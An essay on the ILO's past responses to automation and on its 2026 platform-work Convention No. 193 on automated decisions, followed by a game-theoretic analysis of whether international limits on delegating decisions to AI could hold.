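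Newly independent countries had few factories to automate and wanted more of them, and the ILO was helping them industrialise. Morse had said in 1952 that raising productivity in every sector was the only practicable route to development, although he added that it did not guarantee social progress. Between 1950 and 1965 the ILO sent almost 2,000 experts on 3,000 missions to around 100 countries. Some ran vocational training centres, and others worked to raise output in Indian textile and engineering firms. In November 1957, five months after the automation debate, Morse told reporters in Delhi that the problems of economic expansion were "new in Asia, but old problems in other countries". The ILO was in a poor position to propose a treaty against producing more with each worker when its own experts were helping mills to do so.

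### Notice, income and full employment

The ILO continued to study automation in the 1960s. Cherry (2020), in *Back to the future*, reviewed the material its Bureau of Automation collected and found in it many of the proposals people now make about technology and jobs. None became regulatory policy. Instead, the ILO dealt with lost jobs through general standards on dismissal and employment.

The ILO's 1963 Recommendation on the termination of employment advised employers to dismiss workers only for valid reasons. These included the operational needs of the business, so replacing a worker with a machine could qualify. The Recommendation also advised employers to consult the workers' representatives before cutting jobs and to look for alternatives, such as less overtime, retraining or transfers. Workers who still lost their jobs were to get notice, some income and priority if the employer hired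 again.

Suppose a factory with 500 workers installs machines that do the work of 100. If 40 people retire or leave over the next year, 30 retrain and move to other departments, and less overtime saves 10 jobs, the factory has to dismiss only 20 people, without giving up any of the machines. A rival that dismisses all 100 on the first day saves their wages sooner, which gives it a cost advantage for about a year.

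In 1964 the Conference adopted Convention No. 122, which obliges states to pursue "full, productive and freely chosen employment" as a major goal. More than 110 have ratified it, over seven times as many as accepted the forty-hour week. It is also far easier to comply with, because a state has to pursue an active policy but doesn't have to reach any particular level of employment. The accompanying Recommendation advised governments to get the most out of technical progress and to prevent hardship for people whose jobs it affected. Maul notes that the drafters had developing countries largely in mind. They included provisions on rural job creation and raw material prices, for example.

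This led Morse to launch the World Employment Programme for the ILO's fiftieth anniversary in 1969. It sent economists to advise poor countries on creating jobs. The first mission, to Colombia in 1970, treated inequality as a cause of unemployment and called for land reform and redistribution through taxes. A 1972 mission to Kenya drew attention to the "informal sector" of street traders, small workshops and other businesses that the state hardly regulated.

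The programme also sponsored research on "appropriate technology", meaning methods that suit a country with many workers and little capital. If one bulldozer or 200 labourers can build the same road for the same money, a country with high unemployment may do better to hire the labourers. This was probably the closest the ILO came to questioning the adoption of machines. But the ILO was advising each country on its own choice of methods, and it did not propose a binding agreement among countries to use fewer machines.

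Economists from outside the ILO and a small group of its staff ran the programme, mostly with money from governments such as those of Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. Unions complained that it was outside the control of the ILO's tripartite bodies. Both the employers' and the workers' groups disliked its focus on the informal sector, where neither had many members, and employers and the American government objected to its preference for planning and redistribution. Kenya's government shelved the mission's proposals. Maul considers the programme a success mainly because it changed how development agencies thought about poverty, and finds its effect on employment hard to measure.

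### Containers and the 1973 Dock Work Convention

Before containers, gangs of dockers carried or hoisted cargo piece by piece, and foremen in many ports hired them by the day. The first modern container ship left Newark in April 1956. Dockers would have taken hours to fill or empty a steel container, but a crane could move one in minutes, and factory workers could do the packing.

In the preamble to Convention No. 137, the delegates accepted that containers and similar methods could lower transport costs and raise living standards, and held that dockers should benefit too. States that ratify must have a policy of encouraging permanent or regular work for dockers as far as practicable, and must ensure that dockers get either a minimum amount of work or a minimum income. Each port keeps a register, and registered dockers have priority for dock work. The authorities review the size of the register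 periodically and must limit the harm to dockers if they reduce it.

If a port has 1,000 registered dockers who each earn $20 a day and work five days a week, its weekly wage bill is $100,000. If containers then cut the work by 60% and the dockers share what is left, each works two days and earns $40 a week.

| | Before containers | After containers, full register | After 300 dockers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
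| Registered dockers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Weekly wages for work done | $100,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Average earnings from work | $100 | $40 | $57 |
| Weekly top-up to a $60 minimum | None | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The minimum income costs the employers a third of the $60,000 a week they save on wages, so they have reason to offer older dockers money to retire. Once 300 have retired, there is almost no top-up left to pay. The Convention lets a government set both the minimum and the pensions according to the economic situation of the country and the port, so a poor port could comply with a much lower guarantee.

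Dockers had won bargains like this long before 1973. In 1960 employers on the American Pacific coast agreed to put about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed pay. The dockers' union leaders had concluded that the machines would come anyway, so in return the union gave up work rules that limited labour-saving methods and had kept gangs larger than the job needed. The union had been able to enforce these rules because it controlled who worked in every major port on the coast.

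About two dozen states have ratified Convention No. 137, including France, Spain and Sweden. Britain and the United States have not, though both had dock schemes of their own. Britain had more than 70,000 registered dockers in the mid-1950s and fewer than 10,000 when the government abolished the register in 1989. Many of those who left had taken severance pay. Nobody offered similar compensation to the young men who would have become dockers had the work remained. Dockers outside the register had no claim to priority for dock work.

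### What happened to employment

Some forecasts from the period were very pessimistic. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1950 that automatic machines would cause unemployment worse than that of the 1930s. The June 1964 newspaper article *Gloomy Reading on Automation* pointed out that the American unemployment rate was still about 5% after forty months of growth, and that more young people would soon be looking for work.

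The rate then fell to 3.5% by 1969. The number of employed Americans rose from about 64 million in 1957 to 78 million in 1969, and much of Western Europe was so short of workers that it recruited them from abroad. Unemployment rose again in the 1970s, but the oil crises and the policies that followed them are a more likely cause than a sudden improvement in machines. The fear that automation would soon leave a large part of the population without work was wrong for that generation.

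Predictions of heavy losses in particular occupations were often right. American soft-coal mines employed over 400,000 people in 1950 and fewer than 130,000 in 1969, partly because machines replaced miners and partly because customers switched to oil and gas. Many mining towns in Appalachia stayed poor through the boom. National full employment helped displaced miners only if they could move to the new jobs and do them.

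The good employment record of these decades does not show that the ILO's standards worked. Employment grew quickly in the United States, which has never ratified Convention No. 122, and growth was already strong in Western Europe before the Conference adopted it. Strong demand for goods and workers explains much more of the record than the standards do.

### Why the ILO did not limit machines

Full employment cannot be the main reason the ILO did not restrict machines, although it made compensating workers easier. Unemployment was very high in 1935, and the delegates still chose to shorten hours rather than limit machines. Unemployment was high again in 1982, when the Conference adopted Convention No. 158 on dismissal. That Convention requires employers to inform and consult workers' representatives before dismissing people for technological reasons, but leaves the decision to the employer.

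The kind of harm seems to have mattered more. Morse had mentioned atomic energy and automation together in 1956. In November 1957 the Governing Body put protection against radiation on the agenda for 1959, and in 1960 the Conference adopted a Convention that requires states to set maximum doses. In 1963, the same year as the Recommendation on dismissal, it adopted another Convention that bans the sale of machines with unguarded dangerous parts. The ILO was therefore willing to restrict machines that injured people. It treated machines that replaced people as an economic gain that also did some harm, and the amount of harm depended on what the displaced workers did next.

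A simpler explanation is that no large group of delegates wanted a limit on automation. Communist and capitalist governments were competing to produce more, new states wanted factories, employers wanted lower costs, and most unions preferred a share of the proceeds to a ban. The ILO was built to help countries that want restraint but are afraid to go first. That problem did not arise here, because none of these governments wanted all countries to forgo mechanisation.

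Tripartism reinforced this outcome. Employers and unions are used to bargaining over money, notice and hours, and a machine that raises output gives them more to divide. Their bargains serve people who already belong to an organisation, such as registered dockers, better than those who will never be hired. Both groups were uneasy when the World Employment Programme turned to people outside organised work. A tripartite body can still set firm limits when its members can identify someone who is being hurt, as they did with radiation, but it is likely to settle for compensation when the main complaint is that fewer people are needed.

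Compensation also depends on workers being able to withhold labour that employers need. Pacific coast dockers got their fund because they could still stop every ship when they signed the agreement. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis supposes that AI will reduce the need for labour in most occupations, as containers did on the docks. In that case, workers would have to secure their terms while employers still needed them, and would then need some way other than withholding labour to hold employers and governments to the deal.

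## The 2026 platform work convention and automated decisions

In June 2026 the ILO adopted its first binding rules on automated decisions about workers. Convention No. 193 covers people who get work through digital platforms, such as ride-hailing drivers, food couriers and online data labellers. A state that ratifies it must require platforms to tell workers about the automated systems that manage them, explain serious decisions in writing and, in some cases, review those decisions with a person involved. The Convention does not limit how many decisions platforms can delegate to software, much as the ILO's standards of the 1960s did not limit how many machines employers could install.

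### Who voted for it

Employers had resisted a treaty on platform work for years. In October 2022 a meeting of experts from governments, employers and unions ended without conclusions after a walkout, according to OnLabor, a labour law blog. The Governing Body decided the next year to negotiate a standard anyway. The first round of talks, in 2025, settled little beyond definitions and scope, but the second ended on 12 June 2026 with 406 votes for the Convention, 8 against and 36 abstentions.

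Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* (2026) reported that China voted for the convention and Britain abstained. New Zealand voted against it, as did the United States, which was also withholding its dues. The American delegate, Lorenzo Riboni, said that overly rigid rules would hinder innovation and hurt the workers that governments wanted to help. Published lists of the other abstentions conflict. RIPESS (2026), an international network that promotes cooperatives and similar enterprises, lists Germany as abstaining, while Dawn counts it among the supporters.

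Employers as a group did not oppose the Convention. Every member state can send an employer delegate, yet only eight delegates in total voted no, and the American and New Zealand governments probably cast four of those votes. The totals don't show how many employers abstained or stayed away. Ewa Staworzynska of USCIB, the American employers' council, led the negotiations for employers worldwide and welcomed the result.

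### Notice, responsible use and review

Under the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), a platform is a company that uses automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid services on request. Its workers can be employees or self-employed. Dawn cites World Bank estimates of 154 million to 435 million app-based workers worldwide.

Before people start work, Article 13 requires the platform to tell them, and any organisation that represents them, if it uses automated systems to monitor or evaluate work or to make decisions about it. The platform must also tell them how far these systems affect working conditions or access to work.

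Article 14 requires states to ensure "responsible use" of automated systems, in line with the ILO's fundamental principles. The Convention does not define the phrase, but the principles indicate some of what it requires. A system that sent fewer orders to union members would violate freedom of association, and one that set delivery times riders could meet only by speeding would be hard to reconcile with a safe workplace. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, reads the article as a duty to build labour rights into these systems from the start. De Stefano, a law professor, assisted the workers' side in the negotiations and wrote a draft convention for the international union confederation, so he has some reason to read the final text generously.

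Article 15 applies once an automated system has made a decision. If the decision is significant and harms a worker's arrangements and access to work, the worker can ask for a written explanation. If it withholds pay, suspends or closes an account, or ends the engagement, the worker can also ask for a review, "as appropriate". Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement" in providing these explanations and reviews.

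### One driver's closed account

Leila, an imaginary driver, works through a ride-hailing app in a country that has ratified the Convention. When she signed up, the company told her that software assigns trips, scores drivers and closes accounts for suspected fraud. It did not tell her what the software treats as a sign of fraud, and Article 13 does not clearly require it to.

One Monday the software finds that Leila took a longer route than the map suggested on several trips. It closes her account and withholds $180 in fares without any employee looking at the case, which the Convention allows. When she asks for an explanation, the company must reply "without unreasonable delay", but the Convention sets no number of days. De Stefano thinks the reply should give the main reasons and the factors that influenced the decision, which for Leila would include the routes.

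She also asks for a review. An employee reads her message, finds that the police had closed a bridge on those days, reopens the account and pays her the $180 in withheld fares. The process takes three weeks, during which Leila loses $1,800 in earnings. The Convention does not oblige the company to keep her account open during the review or to pay her for the lost weeks. Article 21 requires states only to provide effective remedies, so any compensation depends on national law.

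The software could instead have left her account open and sent her half as many trips. She could then ask for an explanation, but the Convention does not expressly give her a right to a review. Bot Populi, a website on technology and social justice, warns that task allocation, pricing and ranking may all escape review, although they largely determine what workers earn. De Stefano argues that "suspension" can cover hidden restrictions on an account, but he is discussing Article 17, which prohibits suspensions on discriminatory or unlawful grounds. A company could well dispute his reading.

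### Conditions on delegation, but no limit

A platform can comply with the Convention and still let software make every decision about trips, pay and dismissal. Suppose a company automatically closes 2,000 drivers' accounts a month. If 300 drivers ask for a review and employees reopen 60 of the accounts, software alone has decided the 1,700 cases without a review. Some of those drivers may have deserved to lose their accounts, while others did not know they could object or had already moved to another app.

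The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Software can still recommend closing an account, and the person can agree every time. The Directive also forbids platforms to process certain data, including workers' private conversations and information about their emotional state.

| | Convention No. 193 | EU Platform Work Directive |
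|---|---|---|
| Who can close an account | Software, with a review on request | A person |
| Decisions that software recommends and a person approves | Unclear | Covered |
| Time to answer a request for review | No "unreasonable delay" | Two weeks |
| Employment status | States must ensure correct classification, mainly from the facts | Law presumes employment if the facts show control, unless the platform proves otherwise |
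| States bound | Those that ratify | All 27 EU members |

EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law.

Cost does not seem a good reason for leaving the European limit out of the Convention. If an employee costs $30 an hour and needs 20 minutes per case, the 300 reviews cost the company $3,000 a month, or three cents per driver. Having a person decide all 2,000 closures would cost $20,000 a month, or 20 cents per driver. But requiring a person to assign each trip would add 50 cents to every fare, even at one minute per trip, and a company that followed this rule alone could lose customers.

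### What the negotiators left out

Employers prevailed on employment status. USCIB reports that negotiators "firmly rejected" a presumption of employment like the EU's. States must classify workers correctly, but they keep their own definitions of an employee. This affects pay, because the Convention guarantees the minimum wage only to employees and requires states only to consider extending it to others. Chambers' *Shaping the future of work*, an employer-side account, argues that businesses could not have promised a minimum wage to self-employed entrepreneurs. But many platform workers earn little. Dawn cites a Human Rights Watch survey of American platform workers who made a median of $5.12 an hour after expenses, about 30% below the federal minimum wage.

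The ILO had also planned a Recommendation with more detailed guidance, but negotiators ran out of time to finish it (Human Rights Watch, 2026). According to Bot Populi, several transparency provisions in the draft Recommendation did not make it into the Convention. States can therefore decide whether a platform has to disclose what its software is designed to achieve, which kinds of data it uses and where people take part in its decisions. RIPESS wants the ILO to return to the Recommendation, partly in the hope of adding support for worker-owned platforms.

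The Convention gives unions a right to information but no right to be consulted about how companies design or change their software. De Stefano's draft for the union confederation included consultation, bargaining and impact assessments, but the final text refers to collective bargaining only as a general right. If a company changes its formula and every driver in a city loses 5% of her trips, each can ask for an explanation of her own loss, but their union has no specific right under the Convention to negotiate over the formula.

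### The dispute over vague wording

Bot Populi warns that "appropriate human involvement" will let companies rubber-stamp their software's decisions. De Stefano replies that a review must be done by a person who can consider the worker's account, examine the facts and reverse the decision, because software checking itself with the same data and logic is not a review. His reading fits the word "review" better, but "as appropriate" lets governments adopt a weaker one. Outsiders may also find it hard to verify that a reviewer did more than click a button.

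De Stefano reports that the employers' and workers' spokespersons settled Articles 14 and 15 in private, with the committee's chair present, so governments had few chances to put their understanding on record. Later interpreters will therefore have little evidence of what governments took the articles to mean, and the word "appropriate" could cause a dispute like the one over whether Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike.

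The critics also doubt that self-employed workers will get explanations and reviews, because Article 15 lets states take employment status into account. The text supports De Stefano here. Article 15 gives these rights to "digital platform workers", whom Article 1 defines regardless of employment status, so a state may adapt the procedure for the self-employed but should not exclude them.

The Convention lets a state exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where "special problems of a substantial nature" arise, after consulting employers, unions and any organisations that represent the platforms and their workers. The state must give its reasons to the ILO and, where practicable, extend the Convention to the excluded groups over time. A government could use this clause for small local platforms, as some have exempted family farms from child labour laws, but it could also try to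 exempt a politically powerful company.

States must also protect platforms' "commercially sensitive information", which the Convention does not define. Leila's company could refuse to reveal the signs it uses to detect fraud, reasonably arguing that dishonest drivers would learn to avoid them. It could use the same argument to hide a formula that penalises drivers for refusing badly paid trips. Bot Populi suggests that governments instead require aggregate figures, such as how many accounts a platform closes, how often reviewers reverse the software's decisions and whether some groups lose their accounts more often. Regulators could learn a good deal from these figures without seeing any code.

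Each state must have mechanisms to make platforms comply with the Convention, but can choose which ones. The ILO cannot order a company to reopen an account. Drivers may be able to take a platform to court once their country has ratified the Convention and put it into national law, as Le Poidevin wrote for Reuters.

The negotiators argue that a stricter text would have achieved less. According to Chambers' account, there is no point in adopting a text that states will not ratify. Staworzynska praised the Convention as "principle-based", and Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193 (12 June 2026)* (2026) stresses that it leaves states free to fit its rules to their own laws and collective agreements. British ministers' objections to the Hours Convention only partly support the negotiators' argument, because the ministers found its daily limit too rigid but its other phrases too vague.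 Loose wording probably makes Convention No. 193 easier to ratify but less valuable to a country that applies it strictly.

### Workers outside platforms

Most people managed with the help of software don't work for platforms. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* cites an OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of managers worked in firms that used at least one algorithmic tool to assign, monitor or evaluate work, and the average for the European countries was 79%. Nearly two thirds of the managers who used such tools had at least one concern about the tools' trustworthiness.

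The Convention does not cover these firms. If a supermarket employs a driver and uses the same software as Leila's company to dismiss him, the Convention does not entitle him to an explanation or review. Ordinary employment law may protect him better than it protects Leila, since many countries require a valid reason for dismissal, but it was mostly written with human managers in mind.

EU law fills part of this gap. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so an employer may fall outside the rule by having a person take part, even if that person mostly follows the software. The AI Act classifies several uses of AI in employment as high-risk and gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Neither law gives every worker the Convention's sequence of explanation and review.

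Wolters Kluwer suggests that courts and governments could use the Convention as a model for ordinary workplaces. The ILO's 2011 Convention on domestic workers set a precedent by covering problems, such as violence and harassment, that the ILO later addressed for workers in general. The platform Convention would not be binding in ordinary workplaces, though, and the employers who agreed to its rules did so only for platforms.

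### Ratification and competition between platforms

No state appears to have ratified the Convention by early December 2026. Under the usual rule, it will come into force twelve months after a second state ratifies. In September 2026 union leaders in Mauritius met the labour minister to press for ratification, according to *Mauritius*, an article by BWI, an international federation of building workers' unions. In *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*, the employment law firm Littler considers American ratification unlikely but thinks many European countries may ratify.

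How much a government risks by ratifying first depends on the kind of work. The Convention applies to platforms that operate in a ratifying state's territory and to people who work there. All ride-hailing companies in Port Louis, the capital of Mauritius, would therefore have to follow the same rules. Driving, like house painting, has to be done locally, so these companies could not lose passengers to drivers in another country.

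Online work is more exposed because a platform that pays people in Mauritius to label images could send the same images to workers in a country that has not ratified the convention. Under Article 19, the law of the country where people do the work should "preferably" govern their terms, so a platform can choose which law applies by choosing where its workers are. Reviewing closed accounts costs so little that it is unlikely to drive much work away, but a minimum wage for the self-employed could. RIPESS expects large platforms either to raise their standards everywhere or to look for countries with lighter rules.

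Competition also gave some businesses a reason to support the treaty. CICOPA's *Is this a giant leap in the making* reports that the cooperative movement called in 2025 for a binding convention so that different business models could compete on equal terms. A drivers' cooperative that pays social security contributions can lose passengers to a company that treats its drivers as self-employed and leaves them to pay their own. The Convention would correct this only if a state found that the company's drivers were really employees.

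### The ILO's wider position on AI

ILO Director-General Gilbert Houngbo's report to the same Conference, *A moment of choice* (2026), was about AI. He called for international cooperation "to avoid a race to the bottom in labour protection", applying the founders' argument to a new technology. He also noted that existing labour standards do not explicitly address algorithmic management, though their principles on matters such as discrimination and safety still apply.

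Houngbo expects AI to change many more jobs than it eliminates. The ILO divides occupations into tasks and estimates how many of them generative AI could do. By this method, about a quarter of jobs worldwide have some exposure, mostly in occupations where AI is more likely to help people than replace them. In rich countries, 41% of women's jobs and 28% of men's are exposed, and close to 10% of women's jobs are in the highest exposure category, compared with 3.5% of men's.

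These estimates show what AI could technically do, not how employers will use it. They date from 2025 and leave out AI in robots, so they are a weak guide to more capable systems. Houngbo acknowledged that it was too early to see the full effects in employment data, and cited signs that firms in information technology and finance may already be hiring fewer junior staff. His expectation also rests on the record of earlier technologies, which created new jobs as they destroyed old ones, but that record is less reassuring if AI can do the new jobs too.

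He also worried that relying too much on automated systems may erode people's ability to reason, create and empathise, and he wanted human oversight to remain central in public services. This is close to the concern behind gradual disempowerment, although he wrote more about skills and dignity at work than about political power. He proposed training, social protection and negotiation between employers and unions. He disclosed that he had used ChatGPT to improve the language of parts of the report.

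The ILO's advice on AI in factories follows the same approach. On 17 April 2026, after five days of talks, government, employer and union representatives from 54 countries adopted conclusions on AI in manufacturing, a sector that employs almost 500 million people. They recommended training, safety measures, respect for fundamental rights, more dialogue between employers and unions, and conditions that help companies gain from AI's productivity. Frank Hagemann, the ILO's director of sectoral policies, called productivity and worker protection "not trade-offs but shared goals". The conclusions are non-binding guidance, and the Governing Body was due to consider in November whether to approve them for distribution. Houngbo said new standards were only one of several options and left open whether the ILO needs further rules on AI.

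## How competition over AI delegation differs from competition over labour standards

Convention No. 193 does not limit delegation to AI. A treaty that did would face the competitive pressure the ILO's founders described. Whether a penalty could deter a country from breaking the limit depends on how much the country stands to gain, and with AI that gain may be large and growing.

### A game with two countries

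Suppose countries A and B agree to keep people in charge of certain decisions. Each country then either restrains (keeps to the agreement) or defects (lets AI make those decisions). The payoffs are points that represent everything a government cares about, from income to security.

| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A defects | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

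If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, and so does B, so each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from B does not help, because A would defect even if it trusted B completely.

Now suppose that a country which defects alone pays a penalty of 2. Its payoff falls from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 it gets if both countries restrain. A now prefers to restrain if B does, but still prefers to defect if B defects. The penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which A should restrain if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same.

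More capable AI might raise the lone defector's payoff from 4 to 8. After the old penalty of 2, it would still get 6, compared with 3 from restraint, so the penalty would have to exceed 5 to deter defection.

| Lone defector's payoff | Penalty | Payoff after penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Assurance game |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
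| 8 | 6 | 2 | Assurance game |

A government that expects to escape punishment some of the time will discount the penalty. With a payoff of 8, a penalty of 6 deters a government only if it thinks others will catch it more than five times in six.

A penalty fixed by treaty can also become too small. A penalty of 2 no longer deters defection once the lone defector's payoff reaches 5. If the payoff starts at 4 and doubles every three years, it reaches 5 in about a year, which is less time than the ILO normally takes to adopt a Convention.

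These figures assume that better AI helps only the defector. If every payoff in the first table doubled, mutual restraint would be worth 6 and defecting alone 8, and any penalty above 2 would be enough to deter defection. Similarly, in Im and McLaren's model of union rights, cheaper trade and more profitable investment raise the benefits and costs of strong union rights in the same proportion, so governments have no new reason to weaken them. A narrow limit on delegation, such as a rule that a person must decide dismissals, would let countries that restrain themselves get most of AI's benefits. With a limit on using AI for scientific research, they would give up more each year.

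### Large and small exporters

Chau and Kanbur (2006), in *The Race to the Bottom, from the Bottom*, modelled developing countries of different sizes that compete to export to rich ones. They found that whether a race to the bottom happens depends on demand in the importing countries, the relative sizes of the large exporters, and how much of the market small exporters supply.

A large exporter can pass some of the cost of a higher standard on to its foreign customers. Country A's ten-hour day added $1.20 to the cost of a bolt of cloth. If A supplies half the world's cloth, the world price might rise by 80 cents, and A's mills would absorb only 40 cents. If A supplies 1%, the price would hardly move, and the mills would absorb nearly all of the $1.20. A large exporter therefore has more reason to raise its standards than a small one, though it can pass on less of the cost if many small exporters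 can fill the orders at the old price.

Demand affects how much customers will pay before they buy less. The shape of the demand curve also determines whether a large exporting country responds to a rival's lower standards by lowering its own or by raising them.

The United States and China resemble large exporters because they produce most of the world's leading AI models. If both required a person to approve certain decisions, customers elsewhere would have few better systems to turn to and would probably bear part of the cost. The counterparts of small exporters are companies anywhere that run open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and use. These companies could undercut a common rule if their models were nearly as good.

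### How close the competitors are

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open-weight model's lag as the time since a closed model on public sale first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic.

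A Chinese model that anyone can download trails the best American product by about three months. This is a gap between open and closed models, not between China and the United States, and companies in both countries may have better unreleased models.

Other measures give a wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its researcher Barry, reports a longer lag for hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, since developers can train their models for tests they have seen. Even ten months is short compared with the years governments usually take to negotiate and ratify a treaty.

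A narrow gap between rivals' AI models makes it dangerous for one side to stop improving its models alone. If American companies stopped for a year while a Chinese rival three months behind continued at the same pace, the American companies would end the year nine months behind. A narrow gap also limits how much either side can gain by cheating on an agreement, because the other could catch up within months of finding out. A limit on delegation would not require anyone to stop improving models, unless it covered AI research itself.

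### How fast the gain is growing

AI companies already delegate much of their research to AI, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence of what they gain from it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

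The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Unlike much real work, most of the tasks had clear right answers. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

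Outsiders could easily misjudge the gain from delegating to AI. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress had not changed, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A textile manufacturer's rivals could estimate what longer hours saved him, but a government deciding whether to keep to a limit on AI might have to guess what its competitors would gain by breaking it.

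Measured gains in ordinary work are less clear. In an experiment from February to June 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced software developers 20% slower. METR began a larger experiment that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that it no longer produces a reliable estimate. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the experiment probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. The 20% figure is out of date, but no equally careful estimate has replaced it.

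Customers evidently expect to gain from AI. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. Spending measures how much customers want AI, not how much it increases their output. Still, if that increase grew even a tenth as fast as revenue, it would soon exceed a fixed penalty.

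### Other differences between the two contests

| | Labour standards | AI delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from defecting alone | Often modest and fairly stable, such as under 5% of the cost of a match | Hard to measure, but probably growing fast |
| Military stakes | Mostly indirect | Direct, in weapons and cyberattacks |
| Mobility | Factories and goods take time to move | Software crosses borders at once, but data centres do not |
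| Reversibility | A government can shorten hours again | Difficult once staff and skills are gone |
| Who bears the harm | Mainly a country's own workers | Its own people, and possibly everyone |
| States that matter | Many exporters | A few for building the best models, nearly all for using them |

Restraint is much riskier in military competition than in trade, because a country could lose a war to a rival with faster weapons, rather than just some orders to a rival with cheaper goods. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes simulated dogfights in which an AI system consistently beat an experienced F-16 pilot by manoeuvring faster than a person could. A drone that needs an operator's approval is also useless if the enemy jams the signal.

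Suppose that a side restraining alone gets −4 in the game instead of 0. If a lone defector gets 4 before a penalty of 2, A should restrain only if it is more than 83% confident that B will too, up from 50%. The penalty would have to rise to 6 to bring that threshold back to 50%. A treaty on military AI therefore needs either much heavier penalties or much better evidence of what the other side is doing.

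Governments also have reasons to protect the companies they would have to restrain. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that states tend to remove obstacles for companies that add to national power, and sees this in both American and Chinese AI policy. Cotton manufacturers also had political influence in the 1920s, but no government expected them to supply a decisive weapon.

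Some delegation may be hard to undo. If a benefits office replaces 400 caseworkers with software and tries to reverse the decision ten years later, few people will still know how to judge a claim or train others to do so. Grey and Segerie expect many such choices, each reasonable by itself, to leave a society unable to manage without AI. They argue partly by analogy with satellite navigation, which has weakened people's sense of direction, so this is a plausible risk more than a measured one. The office could reduce the risk by keeping 40 caseworkers to decide a tenth of the claims.

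Cooperation could be easier over AI because the harm spreads more widely. A country that lengthens its working day mostly harms its own workers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state which loses control of a very powerful AI system endangers every state, including itself. If a government thinks that defecting carries a 20% chance of a disaster worth −10, its expected loss is 2 points, the same as the penalty that produced the first assurance game. But a government that does not believe in the risk will ignore it. And if B defects, A faces the same danger whether or not it restrains itself.

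The number of states that matter depends on the limit. If a country will restrain itself only when it expects every important competitor to do the same, and each competitor is independently 90% likely to do so, it can be 90% confident that the condition will be met with one competitor but only 39% confident with nine. A limit on building the most capable systems would mainly concern the United States and China, though either could block it, as Britain and Germany did with the Hours Convention. A limit on how employers or public offices use AI would involve nearly every state. Im and McLaren's model gives reason for pessimism about this second kind of limit, because when many similar countries compete for investment, a slight strengthening of union rights in one drives almost all of its multinational firms to the others.

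### Whether any cheat would win

The most pessimistic view is that an agreement on AI cannot last because any country that broke it would gain a decisive advantage. Much of the reasoning comes from Grey and Segerie, who describe AI development as a contest in which the winner takes most of the reward. They warn that countries could sign an agreement but keep developing AI in secret through classified programmes or private companies. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the only state with superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) might gain a "strategic monopoly" on power.

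Such an advantage would remove the usual reason for keeping agreements, the threat of later retaliation. Suppose that A and B play the original game every year and that both defect for good after the first breach. With a payoff of 4, a lone defector gains 1 point in the first year and loses 2 in each later year, so it is worse off overall by the end of the second year. With a payoff of 8, it gains 5 points in the first year and is not worse off overall until the end of the fourth. If the first year's gain lets it dominate its rival, the rival cannot retaliate and the defector avoids the later losses.

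But delegating most work to AI would give a country no power of this kind. If A keeps human judges while B lets software decide small claims, A's citizens cannot take their disputes to B's courts. Schools, care homes and most public offices are also sheltered from foreign competition, as house painting was in the 1920s. A's taxpayers may pay more for these services, which could slow its economy a little and affect exporters indirectly, but A can bear this for years while it tries to persuade other countries.

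A government that breaks an agreement to limit delegation also gains less if its AI systems are unreliable. Automated trading gave fast firms an advantage before stock exchanges had adequate safeguards, and in 2010 it contributed to a crash in which some shares briefly fell to one cent. A government that hands over tax assessments too early might likewise spend more on correcting errors than it saved on staff. This deterrent is temporary because AI systems are improving quickly, and a government that overestimates them may break the agreement anyway.

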